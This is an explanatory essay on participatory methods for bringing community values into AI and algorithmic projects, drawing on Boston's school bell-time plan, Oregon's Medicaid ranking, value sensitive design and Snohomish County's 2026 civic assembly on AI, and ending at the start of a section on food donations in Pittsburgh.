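# Building community values into AI and data projects from the start: participatory methods, regulatory toolkits and the evidence

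## What are collective values, and why bring them in early?

The people who build an AI or data system have to decide what it is for, which data it will use and what counts as a good result. Participatory approaches bring the people the system will affect into those decisions. The methods come from workplace design, town planning and democratic theory. Practitioners use the word "participatory" for anything from a two-hour session to a project that a community runs itself. Much of the argument in the field is about whether people should join while the system's purpose is still open or after the team has settled it.

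In 2017, Boston tried to reschedule its schools by algorithm. The district was spending about $120 million a year on school buses, and it staggered opening times so that one bus could serve several schools. It had not restructured those times since 1990. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes the case in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) and a companion essay, both in The Regulatory Review. Under the old timetable, white students were the only group whose most common start time fell in the popular slot between 8 and 9 a.m., and only 39 percent of them had it. A team from MIT's Operations Research Center won a public contest to improve the timetable. Its plan gave the popular slot to about 54 percent of students in every major racial and ethnic group. More high schools would open later, which suits teenagers' sleep, fewer small children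 would go home in the dark, and the district could save up to $15 million a year.

The school committee approved the change in December 2017. Families then learned that 84 percent of schools would get new hours within nine months, some shifting by two hours or more. Some elementary pupils would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". About two weeks after the vote, the superintendent withdrew the new times, and the district kept only the new bus routes. In a statement published by WHDH, a local television station, he said the new times had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

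Some of the opposition came from better-off families defending good start times. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito recalls a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, in a district where white families make up about 15 percent. Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article against the changes and later came to think he had known only half the story. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, as did the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*, their representatives granted that the plan spread the changes across racial groups, but still expected the burden to fall on families of color because those parents more often hold low-wage jobs.

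The computation worked correctly, but its measure of equity counted only who ended up with which start time, and left out what families would have to rearrange to adapt. The district chose to leave this out. It had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal and preferred others, although it recognised that change might be hardest for poorer families. It had also reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. Goodman argues that this consultation fell short because officials asked people in the abstract what they wanted from buses and bell times, and gave them almost no contact with the model itself.

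### Values, stakeholders and affected communities

A value is something that a person or group holds important in life, such as a child's sleep or a fair share of a public service. A preference is narrower and ranks the available options, such as an 8:30 school start over a 7:15 one. Two families can share a value and rank the options differently, and one word can cover several values. Goodman points out that "equity" in Boston could have meant equal shares of the unpopular early starts, equal shares of the disruption, or start times that follow need. The MIT plan did well at sharing the good slots equally, but the civil rights groups attacked it over the disruption. Other parents and students did not want to begin from equity at all. The Boston Teachers Union published a statement in which they asked the district to start from respect for students and families.

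A collective value is something a group has decided, through some group process, is important for a system that affects it.

Stakeholders are all those with an interest in a project or power over it. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) note in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that several design traditions count indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system they never use. One of these traditions is value sensitive design, a method for building the values of both users and affected non-users into technical choices. An affected community is a narrower group, made up of the people whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it. In the fight over Boston's school bell times, the mayor was a stakeholder because it became one of the worst crises of his tenure, while a six-year-old due at school by 7:15 belonged to the affected community. Being affected does not give people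 a say. A researcher on a social welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that children are stakeholders as well, "but they don't have any agency", because the law does not let them make the decisions.

### Three meanings of "collective"

A value can be collective because most members of a group hold it, each for their own reasons. Researchers can find such a value with a survey, without the members ever meeting. A value can also be collective because members debated it and agreed on it, perhaps changing their minds along the way. Finally, analysts can combine individual preferences into a collective result, such as an average score or a tally of rankings, which may not match any one person's view. Deliberation theorists object that this method ignores how people revise their opinions when they hear evidence, but it can include far more people than a meeting could.

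Oregon tried all three around 1990 with a ranked list of medical treatments. The list involved no AI, but the state computed the first version by formula. Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. An eleven-member commission had to rank the treatments so that the legislature could set a cutoff for coverage.

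Ian Timm, whose citizens' group ran two rounds of community meetings, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Oregonians turned out to value "quality of life more than length of life". It is uncertain whether most Oregonians shared this value. Bodenheimer (1997) reports in *The Oregon Health Plan* that two thirds of those attending the commission's forums were health care providers and only 5 percent were Medicaid recipients.

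The aggregate came from a telephone survey. Interviewers asked 1,001 residents to rate six functional limitations and 23 symptoms from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, explains how such ratings become weights. On the Californian scale that Oregon adapted, a person with no health problems scores 1. A cough or wheeze takes off 0.257, spending most of the day in a bed or chair takes off 0.077, and being unable to carry on one's main occupation takes off 0.061:

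1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605

The commission used scores like this and data on outcomes to estimate each treatment's net benefit, then compared it with the cost. The resulting rankings were peculiar. The first list might have covered tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis, according to *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011). Education Week's *Child Advocates Take Aim at Ore. Health-Care Plan* (1990) reported that services for people with AIDS came near the bottom. Interviewers had asked about health states and had not asked anyone to compare treatments, and ranking by the ratio of cost to benefit can put a cheap treatment with a small benefit above an expensive one that saves a life.

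So the commissioners deliberated and sorted the treatments into 17 categories. They ranked the categories, putting treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Then they moved individual items "by hand" where the order conflicted with their common sense.

Some treatments keep a patient alive but leave lasting disability. The value that Timm heard at the meetings counts against ranking them high, but the commissioners put their whole category third of 17. Under the formula, a treatment's rank depended on its price and on how severe telephone respondents had rated the disability. Each of these approaches has some claim to express what Oregonians valued.

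The case is only limited evidence about averaging. CancerNetwork, an oncology news site, reported that the commission's chair called the first list "disastrous" but also found that most of the necessary cost-effectiveness data did not exist. The choice of method also mattered less for most treatments than the tooth caps example suggests. Federal officials rejected the plan in 1992, saying it undervalued life with a disability. The commission then rebuilt the list using an entirely different method, and 85 percent of the items stayed in almost the same position.

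### The value choices in a project

Boston's team and Oregon's commission made value choices at points that can look purely technical, and the same points recur in most AI projects.

The earliest choice is whether to build anything. Boston could have left its 1990 timetable alone, which would have spared families the upheaval but kept the racial gap, so declining to build is also a value choice. The next choice is the system's purpose. The district asked for efficient bus routes and for bell times that were "equitably and efficiently balanced". It did not ask the contestants for a tool that would let the public question the results, and it got none. The choice of data then determines whose circumstances the system can take into account. A school district, for example, knows where its pupils live but seldom knows when their parents' shifts begin.

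The objective is the quantity that the software is designed to maximize or minimize. A team turns its purposes into weights, and anything without a weight has no effect on the result, as happened with stability in Boston. The choice of model also determines who can examine the trade-offs, because a precise model may be too slow or too opaque for outsiders to explore. Thresholds turn a continuous quantity into a yes or a no. Boston wanted more high school students starting after 8 a.m. and fewer young children leaving after 4 p.m., and each cut-off determines which families count as a success. In a system that flags cases for investigation, the threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed cases, which harm different people.

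Deployment raises questions about how quickly to introduce a system and how people can appeal its decisions. Boston allowed nine months, with no phase-in and no special process for families who wanted an exception. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) add a maintenance phase, which covers how long the model stays valid, what should trigger a rollback, and who may recommend shutting it down. They want citizens to share in decisions at every phase and to hold a veto. They developed the scheme from four workshops with twenty researchers, practitioners and advocates in Montréal, and have not tested it on a working project.

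### Collingridge's dilemma

Each of these choices narrows the next. A team that has fixed its objective can still adjust a threshold, but it is unlikely to reconsider whether the system should exist. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet see what it will do. By the time they can see its effects, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

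Teams should involve people early because changes are harder to make later. Before a team fixes the purpose, data and objective, someone can add a constraint or talk the team out of the project in a few meetings. Later, the same request means new data, a renegotiated contract or a public reversal. But early involvement is limited because people can respond only to a description of the project. Boston's families heard about equity, health and savings, which few would oppose. They could not have known that these goals meant a 7:15 school start for their own child, so holding the same meetings a year earlier would not have helped.

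Boston also departs from Collingridge's picture in that the software stayed easy to change. The MIT team's program ran in about half an hour, and Goodman thinks a new run with more weight on stability might have won more support, though with somewhat less equity. But by December, time and goodwill had run out.

One way to ease the dilemma is to show people the effects of their choices while they can still change them. Two of the Boston developers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried this in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, they replaced the precise model of bus costs with a rough one that produced a schedule in tens of seconds, and gave officials a spreadsheet where they could select constraints and see the results. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that the district changed the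 hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved.

The comparison with Boston is loose. A new California law already required later starts, the schools were returning from a year online, and officials, not families, explored the options. San Francisco gives some reason to think that seeing consequences helps people choose, but little evidence of what a community would do with the same tool.

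Collingridge advised favouring decisions whose errors are quick to detect and easy to reverse. For participation, that means consulting people at the start, to settle purposes and rule things out, and again once there is something for them to look at.

### Where the practice came from, and its four modes

Researchers and trade unions in Scandinavia began joint design projects in the 1970s, as employers brought computers into factories and offices and skilled workers feared for their jobs and their craft. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, put the beginnings early in the decade, while Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, put the union projects late in it. This practice became known as participatory design. It centers on mutual learning: designers study how people actually do the work, workers find out what the technology could do,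 and the two groups try out alternatives together. The approach was explicitly political, based on workers' democratic right to shape their tools. Strong unions backed workers when they claimed that right, support that most parents facing a school district can't count on.

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which drew on city planning in the United States, ranks participation on eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to manage citizens. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because citizens can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real influence over the decision. Arnstein argued that participation keeps the status quo in place unless it shifts power. Critics of AI projects now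 use the term "participation-washing" when a team calls its work participatory but those involved could not change anything important.

Delgado and colleagues drew on Arnstein and others for a scale of four modes, which runs by how much people may decide:

- People are consulted when they state preferences and the team does the deciding. A poll on start times would be an example.
- They are included when they deliberate over options that the team has drawn up, such as three finished timetables.
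- They collaborate when they help to create the candidates, for instance by drafting timetables alongside the modellers.
- They own the process when they shape its rules as well as its outcome, including whether to reschedule at all.

Boston's outreach was mostly consultation, as was most of the work that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. They offer the scale as a description and, unlike Arnstein, do not treat the far end as the right goal for every project. The mode of participation is also separate from its timing, so a community that a district consults in the first month may end up with less influence than one that redrafts the schedule in the tenth.

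### The instrumental and the normative argument

Supporters of involvement give two kinds of reason. The instrumental reason is that involvement leads to better results. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say in what will affect them, whether or not the results improve. The Scandinavian tradition has used both: workers had a right to influence, and Elmqvist and colleagues add that workers resisted new technology less when they had it.

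Evidence could disprove the instrumental argument that involving people makes systems better. Testing it requires comparing systems built with and without involvement, and some agreement on what "better" means. Delgado and colleagues point out that a better system may be one that fits people's needs or one that brings its designers more profit or legitimacy, and these can conflict. People often hope that participation will build trust, but Magana Arango and Shilton, who reviewed 95 participatory projects, call the relationship between participation and trustworthy AI "complex and unproven".

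The normative argument would still hold if studies found no improvement. The evidence relevant to it is whether people could change or refuse anything, who got the chance, and what they had to give up to take part. One Montréal workshop participant told Mushkani and colleagues that monthly meetings are sustainable only if the budget pays for community members' childcare and travel. Without that funding, a right to participate is worth less to people who can't easily afford these expenses.

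In Boston the two arguments lead to different conclusions. By the district's own measures, public pressure made the result worse, because the old disparity in start times remained and most of the savings were lost. Ito believes families would have considered the plan better overall if they had understood its purpose, while Goodman accepts that too many of them might have rejected it however well anyone explained it. If families had a right to refuse the plan, they used it. But Ito also suspects that those who were happy with their new hours paid less attention. If so, the loudest objections came from the people with the most to lose.

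## Who should take part, and how do teams learn what they value?

How a team finds people to ask about a community's values affects what it will hear. In Boston, if Ito is right, the families who liked their new school hours mostly kept quiet, so the district heard mainly from the rest.

### Four ways to choose people

An open call lets anyone come. It costs little, and nobody can say the organisers shut them out. But the people who answer tend to have free time or a grievance. Jillian Youngblood directs Civic Genius, a nonprofit program that runs public deliberations in the United States. In The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), she complains that ordinary public meetings draw "professional citizens" and miss working families and young adults. Her colleague Mackey Guenther, who used to collect comments on planning for the city of Edmonds, near Seattle, says in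 KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that older, retired homeowners are often overrepresented in such efforts. Oregon's forums skewed instead towards health care providers.

A team can also recruit through community organisations, such as a tenants' association or a disability charity. This reaches people who would ignore a letter from city hall, and the organisation can vouch for the team. It misses people who belong to no organisation, and members of groups too small or too busy to spare anyone. It also lets the organisation's staff influence who takes part.

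Random selection takes that choice away from everyone. Organisers invite a large number of people by lot, then draw a panel from those who accept so that it mirrors the population on traits such as age, sex, race and neighbourhood. Someone with no strong opinion and no connections has a chance of a seat. But people still decide whether to answer the letter, and some are on no mailing list. Small groups can also disappear. Suppose 2 percent of a county's residents use a wheelchair and the organisers draw 40 people from the whole county. Each draw misses wheelchair users with probability 0.98, so the chance of a panel without a single one is

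0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

Organisers can reserve seats for a group, but only if they think to do so beforehand. If there are 40 seats, a proportional share for a group that makes up 2 percent of the population is less than one seat.

Appointed representatives speak for a group because of a position they hold, as when a union names a delegate or a mayor picks an advisory panel. Delegates can follow a project for years and learn how to bargain, and members can replace one who serves them badly. The Scandinavian workplace projects depended on unions that named delegates. Appointment works less well for people who have no organisation to represent them, and it tends to hide disagreement within a group because a delegate usually presents a single view.

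The best way to choose participants depends on whom the system affects. For rules that will cover every resident of a county, a lottery is arguably the fairest method. If a system will score families under investigation by child protection services, a lottery of all residents would select almost none of those families, so the team should recruit them directly.

### How AI researchers recruit

Researchers seldom use lotteries to recruit for AI projects. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) coded 37 projects by who took part, who recruited them and how. Researchers usually made the first contact, most often through organisations. They tended to recruit people who would use the system or who would label or supply its data, and less often recruited the people it would make decisions about. One team building a tool for health care workers left out patients, whose connection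 to the tool was less direct.

Most of the participation in these projects took place while teams were building datasets or monitoring systems already in use. By then a team has normally settled the project's purpose. Kim and colleagues picked the projects to show the variety of practice, and stopped adding new ones when they no longer found new kinds of recruitment, so their counts don't measure how common any practice is across the field. Several of the projects also described their recruitment in too little detail to classify.

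Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, four at universities and one at a nonprofit, to learn what the papers left out. All five relied heavily on people they already knew, and one said of recruitment that "a lot of it is vibes". Cold outreach had mixed results. Another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits, and no collaborations followed.

The interviewees had practical reasons for working this way. Funders are less willing to pay for community projects than for defense work, and academics advance their careers through technical novelty, which a charity's problem may not require. Ethics review and other logistics also take time. One researcher left out a whole group of stakeholders because including them could have added years to the study, but later regretted it and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

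Personal networks help teams start a project, but they limit whom the teams hear from. The interviewee at the nonprofit made cold calls because relying on existing contacts means "talking to the same people with the same interests".

Securing a partner's support did not ensure that the system stayed in use. Three of the five said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Either the researchers had moved to other universities, or a change in how the nonprofit collected data had made the algorithm obsolete. One collaboration broke down just before deployment, although the nonprofit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. In hindsight, the researcher thought the partners should have attended many more meetings, including the technical ones.

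Kim and colleagues conclude that the relationship between researchers and communities largely determines how a project turns out. The accounts they collected are consistent with this, but they approached only researchers they already knew of and interviewed nobody from a community group, so their evidence on why partnerships failed comes only from researchers' memories. They also did not compare projects that recruited in different ways. Long relationships may produce better systems, but researchers who have them may also have more money and more secure jobs, which could itself improve the results.

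### Payment, trust and speaking for others

Payment makes it easier for people on low incomes to take part, though the sums are often small. Civic Genius paid residents $500 for about 40 hours in the civic assembly described below, or $12.50 an hour. This is less than Washington State's minimum wage, although the organisers also provided childcare. When a team works through a community organisation, the organisation's staff also need to be paid for phoning people and making arrangements, as the interviewee at the nonprofit told Kim and colleagues.

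Payment does not make up for a lack of trust. The same interviewee warned that an offer of payment from a stranger can come across "like weird marketing research". Residents also judge university researchers by how their institution has treated the neighbourhood in the past. Communities have told researchers that they object to people who turn up, collect material for a paper and leave. A refusal may therefore be a considered judgment about the institution, which a team could mistake for lack of interest.

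Small projects often end up with one person speaking for a whole group, and that person is likely to be unusual. Kim's interviewee at the nonprofit had found directors of advocacy or programming promising to approach, because their position suggests that the organisation has capacity to spare. A director of advocacy at a homelessness charity knows a great deal about homelessness but is probably not homeless. Someone with direct experience can't show, from one life, how much the lives of others in the group vary. After a year of meetings, the representative also knows the project's constraints well and may start making excuses for the team.

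Teams can reduce the problem by recruiting several people from the same group who are likely to disagree, and by giving representatives time to show members a draft before agreeing to anything. They can also publish whom they left out and why, as some of the 37 projects did. This stops readers from mistaking one person's view for the community's, though it doesn't bring in the people who were left out.

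### People with no direct tie to the system

All these routes depend on a team knowing roughly where to look. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) study people whom teams don't know where to find. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. Examples include someone whose old forum posts went into a training set and a screenwriter whose scripts did.

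They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, three from each group, and sorted their experiences into three types: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner. Many interviewees fitted more than one role. One, for example, had become an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker.

Ajmani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into three steps, each of which depends on the one below. People are informed when they know and understand enough to decide whether to take part. They consent when they can agree or refuse without pressure. They have agency when they can shape what comes out of their participation. A website's terms of service usually fail at the first step, since hardly anyone could work out from them what will happen to their data, and uninformed agreement is not real consent. Ajmani and colleagues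 also cite projects that failed only at the third step. Participants knew what they had joined and had agreed to it, but the researchers then tried to "fix" their opinions.

The definition is very broad, covering both AI developers and the people whose writing they use, and it includes no rule for deciding whose claim comes first. But it does show that recruiting participants by place leaves some people out. A county can write to its residents about a chatbot it plans to buy, but the people whose writing trained the chatbot live all over the world, and the county has no practical way to invite them. If they are to have a say, the company that builds the model has to give it to them.

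### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design was an early attempt to make designers consider people other than the user. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed it from the 1990s on. A team using it moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation.

In the conceptual investigation, the team lists the people who will use the system and the others it will affect. It identifies which values are at stake for each group, where those values conflict, and how to define terms such as "privacy". In the empirical investigation, the team surveys, interviews or observes those people to find out whether they care about the listed values and what they do in practice. In the technical investigation, the team examines how particular features support or hinder each value, then designs features that support it better.

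*The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to a camera that overlooked a public plaza and sent live pictures to a large screen in an office, as a kind of window. The office workers were the users. The people crossing the plaza were affected non-users, whom most designers would never have consulted. In the conceptual part of the work, the researchers had to decide whether anyone has a claim to privacy where strangers can already see them. They then surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed 120 more, some watching the screen and some in view of the camera. Most wanted some degree of privacy even in public, and more women than men had concerns about the camera.

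Those answers make a broad worry specific enough for a designer to address. For instance, the designer could lower the resolution until faces blur, though this would also make the rest of the view less clear.

This work gives a team a list of stakeholders, working definitions of their values and a set of design requirements. But the team keeps most of the power, because it draws up the list and decides whose interests take priority when the office workers' pleasure in the view conflicts with the walkers' privacy. Ajmani and colleagues report another criticism, that the category of affected non-users is so broad that the people with the most to lose can be overlooked.

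### Workshops and surveys

In a co-design workshop, the people affected by a system do some of the designing. The team usually begins with a scenario, a short story about someone using or encountering the system in daily life, and participants say where the story goes wrong for them. They then change it, often by sketching a screen, acting out a conversation or rearranging paper cards that stand for steps in a decision. Between sessions, the team builds a rough prototype from what the participants made. Participants try it at the next meeting, and the team revises it.

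Workshops produce sketches, prototypes and a list of things the system must or must never do. They also bring out people's reasons, which can be more useful than the sketches. According to Ajmani and colleagues, researchers who involved parents in work on child welfare algorithms better understood where the algorithms might fall short as a result.

An early workshop runs into Collingridge's dilemma because participants respond to a system they can only imagine, which may be more capable or more sinister than anything the team could build. An engineer has to decide which records the system reads, what it displays and what happens when its output is uncertain. A participant may rightly say that the system should treat people with dignity, but every design under consideration may be compatible with that. The engineer can use the remark once someone asks a follow-up question, such as whether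 dignity would mean a human voice on the phone even if the wait were 20 minutes longer. An engineer who attends the workshop can ask such questions instead of having to guess from the notes a month later.

A survey covers more people but in less depth. The team defines a population, draws a sample and asks each person the same questions separately. If some groups answered less often than others, the team gives their answers more weight. ClickOnDetroit's *Detroit survey finds limited support for AI in government beyond missing-child identification* (2026) describes a University of Michigan survey of 2,100 residents. Support for the city's use of AI was 57 percent for identifying missing children, 38 percent for monitoring neighbourhoods, 34 percent for identifying crime suspects and 30 percent for managing water systems.

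A simple random sample of 2,100 has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the difference between the results for missing children and water is real, which no workshop could have established. But the percentages don't explain why people were warier of AI in the waterworks than in police work. They may have thought about the consequences of a failure, or wondered what AI would do there. They may also have been thinking of Flint, some 70 miles away, where the water supply poisoned people. City officials who wanted to act on the result would need to know the reason.

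### A mini-public in Snohomish County

A mini-public is meant to combine the fair selection of a survey with the discussion of a workshop. Organisers draw a small group by lot, give it time and expert advice, and ask it for recommendations. In 2026 Snohomish County in Washington, which has more than 870,000 residents, held one on how the county government should use AI. Americans often call a mini-public a civic assembly, and Youngblood knows of no earlier one on this subject. The county council had voted three to one for the idea. According to KNKX, the assembly came about partly because reporters had found city officials in the region using ChatGPT for emails, speeches and policy drafts.

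Civic Genius, which ran the selection, mailed 15,000 letters, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then used software to draw a representative sample from those who replied, as the organisers explain in the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*.

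The organisers selected 40 residents, and that number appears in most summaries of the event. Only 32 came on the first day, and 29 finished. It is unclear whether those 29 still matched the county's makeup.

They met over three weekends in May and June. On the first weekend, they questioned specialists in technology, law and government, including a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of AI tools that the county was already using, among them license plate cameras, Microsoft Copilot and a program called Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. The list surprised some participants. One of them, Hillary Moralez, complained to KNKX that the county had already decided a great deal without asking residents. The assembly came too late to influence the choice of those tools, though it could still inform the county's later purchases.

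On the second weekend, the participants acted out scenes. In one, a caller reporting a heart attack could not get an automated phone system to recognise that the call was urgent. They then wrote proposals, pinned them to the walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes.

The heart attack scene shows how speculative input can be about a different system from the one in question. People still answer 911 calls in Snohomish County, and Cora only suggests questions to them. The scene may have helped participants see why they want a human on the line, which is useful to a council deciding whether to replace operators. It would not help Cora's engineers decide which question the program should suggest first.

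On the third weekend, the group edited its proposals on screen and voted anonymously by phone. A proposal needed 80 percent support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. Proposals backed by more than half the group but less than 80 percent also went into the final report, labelled "broad support".

With so few voters, a single person could decide the outcome. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or class of jobs, failed with 79 percent of the vote. If all 29 voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing. Eleven of the people originally selected were not there to vote.

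The proposals also differ in how much they settle:

| Proposal | Support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI only if it is the best solution to the problem | 100% | Who compares the alternatives, and what "best" means |
| Have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal | Over 95% | Which results count as harmful |
| Tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI communication system | Over 95% | Very little |
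| Audit each system as often as its level of risk requires | Over 95% | The levels, the intervals and the pass mark |
| Use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a department or class of jobs | 79%, not passed | Whether the county may cut single posts |

The only unanimous proposal is also one of the vaguest. It would have been hard to vote against, and supporters and opponents of AI could each expect it to work in their favour. The rule about telling residents is much more precise, and a programmer could implement it in an afternoon. The assembly also proposed a "human oversight board" of independent experts, community members and county employees, which would have to fill many of the remaining gaps. One participant, Mhindra Lukka, said the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it.

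The small groups came up with overlapping ideas, which Youngblood takes as a sign that the ideas will appeal widely. The overlap is some evidence of that, but the groups had also listened to the same speakers and answered the same question, which would make their ideas alike. A random sample of 29 people would estimate county opinion with a margin of error of about 18 points. A better reason to listen to the assembly is that its members had spent about 40 hours on the subject, which few survey respondents have done.

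The organisers also controlled the question. Youngblood had told The Herald that members "start with a blank page", but Jessica Rhodes, a participant who works in an elementary school, found that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centers. Youngblood answered that they had to protect everyone's time and keep to what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental proposals outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators added them to the report as an appendix. On Delgado and colleagues' scale, the residents collaborated, since they drafted the proposals themselves, but they had no say over the scope or what happened next.

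### What the county did with the proposals

The council was due to receive the report on July 8, 2026. Before the assembly met, The Herald reported that the council would be expected to say which proposals it planned to carry out, which it did not, and why. Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers behind the project, said that the council probably could not adopt them all, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed them away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*).

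The council recognised the assembly's work that month, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. This did not commit it to adopting any of the 35 proposals, and no news report by early December described any of them becoming county policy. Mead and his colleague Nate Nehring were on the program for a public discussion of the assembly on November 2. The announcement, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, mentions the approved proposals but no action by the county. Five months is not long for a council to draft rules and hold hearings. Still, the assembly has so far given better evidence that residents can agree on rules for AI than that a government will adopt them.

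### Do people know enough to decide?

A common objection to all these methods is that most people don't understand the technology. Some of the Snohomish participants arrived without knowing what a large language model was. Mead himself expected some of their ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable", but he also expected some that the council could never have thought of.

The usual reply is that many of the choices in a project are not technical. For example, whether a sick person should have to talk to a machine depends on what we owe people in trouble, and a computer science degree doesn't help answer that. Milka Pantelic, who led the acting exercise, called the participants "experts in their own life".

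I find most choices harder to sort than that, including one that came up at the assembly. KNKX reports that one group wanted the county to drop any system that an audit showed to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time, while others preferred a limit closer to 5 percent. How much error to tolerate is partly a technical question, because an overall error rate doesn't show which errors a program makes. Suppose a program screens 1,000 calls, of which 50 are real emergencies, and labels every call routine. Its error rate would be 5 percent, which would satisfy both groups even though the program missed every emergency.

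The participants needed someone to explain that one overall rate can hide the difference between false alarms and missed cases. Once they know this, they can say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more heart attack, a question on which a statistician has no special authority. They seem to have been close to the point already, since Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace, recalls in *A New Way to Hear from the Public* that they asked whether AI systems could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate".

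The objection also applies to the councilmembers who will vote on the assembly's proposals. Mead thinks the assembly's members probably know more about AI than any councilmember does. Councils still vote, with help from advisers, and an assembly can rely on advisers too.

This makes the choice of advisers important, and one weakness of Snohomish County's assembly was that no county employee spoke to it. The county executive kept staff away to protect the independence of the process, according to the county's communications director, though Nehring had recommended sending IT staff. Several participants wondered why they could not hear from the people they were writing rules for. University experts could explain how language models work, but only the staff knew how the county used its own tools from day to day and what following a new rule would involve.

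Technical teams have gaps in their knowledge too. One computer scientist told Kim and colleagues that "we just do not have any of the expertise needed" to approach community members directly. On some of the projects they heard about, one group of researchers dealt with the community while another built the system, so the builders had little contact with the people it would affect.

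## How are values turned into a working algorithm?

Once a team has heard what people value, someone has to express those values in a form a computer can calculate with. A word like "equity", which could have meant several things in Boston, needs a single definition before any code can run.

### From a value to a requirement

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes the translation as a three-level hierarchy. Values, at the top, are general statements of what is desirable. Norms, in the middle, spell out what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough to build and check.

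To move down the hierarchy, a team needs a conception of the value, meaning an account of what the word covers. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what, and a database that stores their decisions.

The same happens with a charity that collects surplus food from shops and shares it out among food pantries and shelters. Its staff and volunteers want the sharing to be fair, which could mean at least three things:

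| Conception of fairness | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Every organisation gets about as much as the others | Favour the organisation with the fewest donations in the last three months |
| Shares according to need | Food goes first to the people who can least afford it | Favour organisations that serve neighbourhoods with high poverty rates |
| A fair burden on volunteers | Nobody has to drive unreasonably far | Rule out trips of more than 30 minutes |

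Each requirement captures only part of its norm. A neighbourhood's poverty rate describes an area, so a pantry that feeds homeless people in a rich district would score as if its clients were rich. Counting donations treats a carload of bread and a carload of meat as equal. Van de Poel suggests working up the hierarchy as well, by asking what an existing requirement is for. A charity that finds the "fewest donations" rule in its old software could ask whether anyone there wanted equal shares.

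Some requirements cannot be expressed as numbers. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) break each value into criteria and look for signs of them in measurements, working practices and cues that users can see. For the food charity, a measurement might be the share of food going to the poorest areas, a practice might be a yearly review with the pantries, and a cue might be a note telling the dispatcher why the program recommends a particular shelter.

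Requirements also conflict. If most donors are in wealthy areas, sending food to the poorest neighbourhoods means longer drives. Van de Poel lists four ways to handle a conflict between values, and each would give the charity a different algorithm. It could optimise, by deciding how many extra minutes of driving are justified to reach a poorer neighbourhood. It could set a minimum standard for each value, for instance by capping trips at 30 minutes and choosing the neediest organisation within reach. It could redefine a value, judging fairness over a month instead of trip by trip, so that a few long drives would be enough to be fair. Or it could look for a new design that avoids the conflict, such as a collection point halfway.

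Designers' own views can enter the algorithm whenever someone chooses a conception of a value, selects data to represent it or decides how to resolve a conflict. Van de Poel argues that designers shouldn't accept stakeholders' values uncritically, because people sometimes consider it important to treat others worse because of their race or age. Van de Poel wants a group to examine the reasons behind these values together so that designers don't judge them alone, but that still means setting aside some of what people say.

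### Food donations in Pittsburgh

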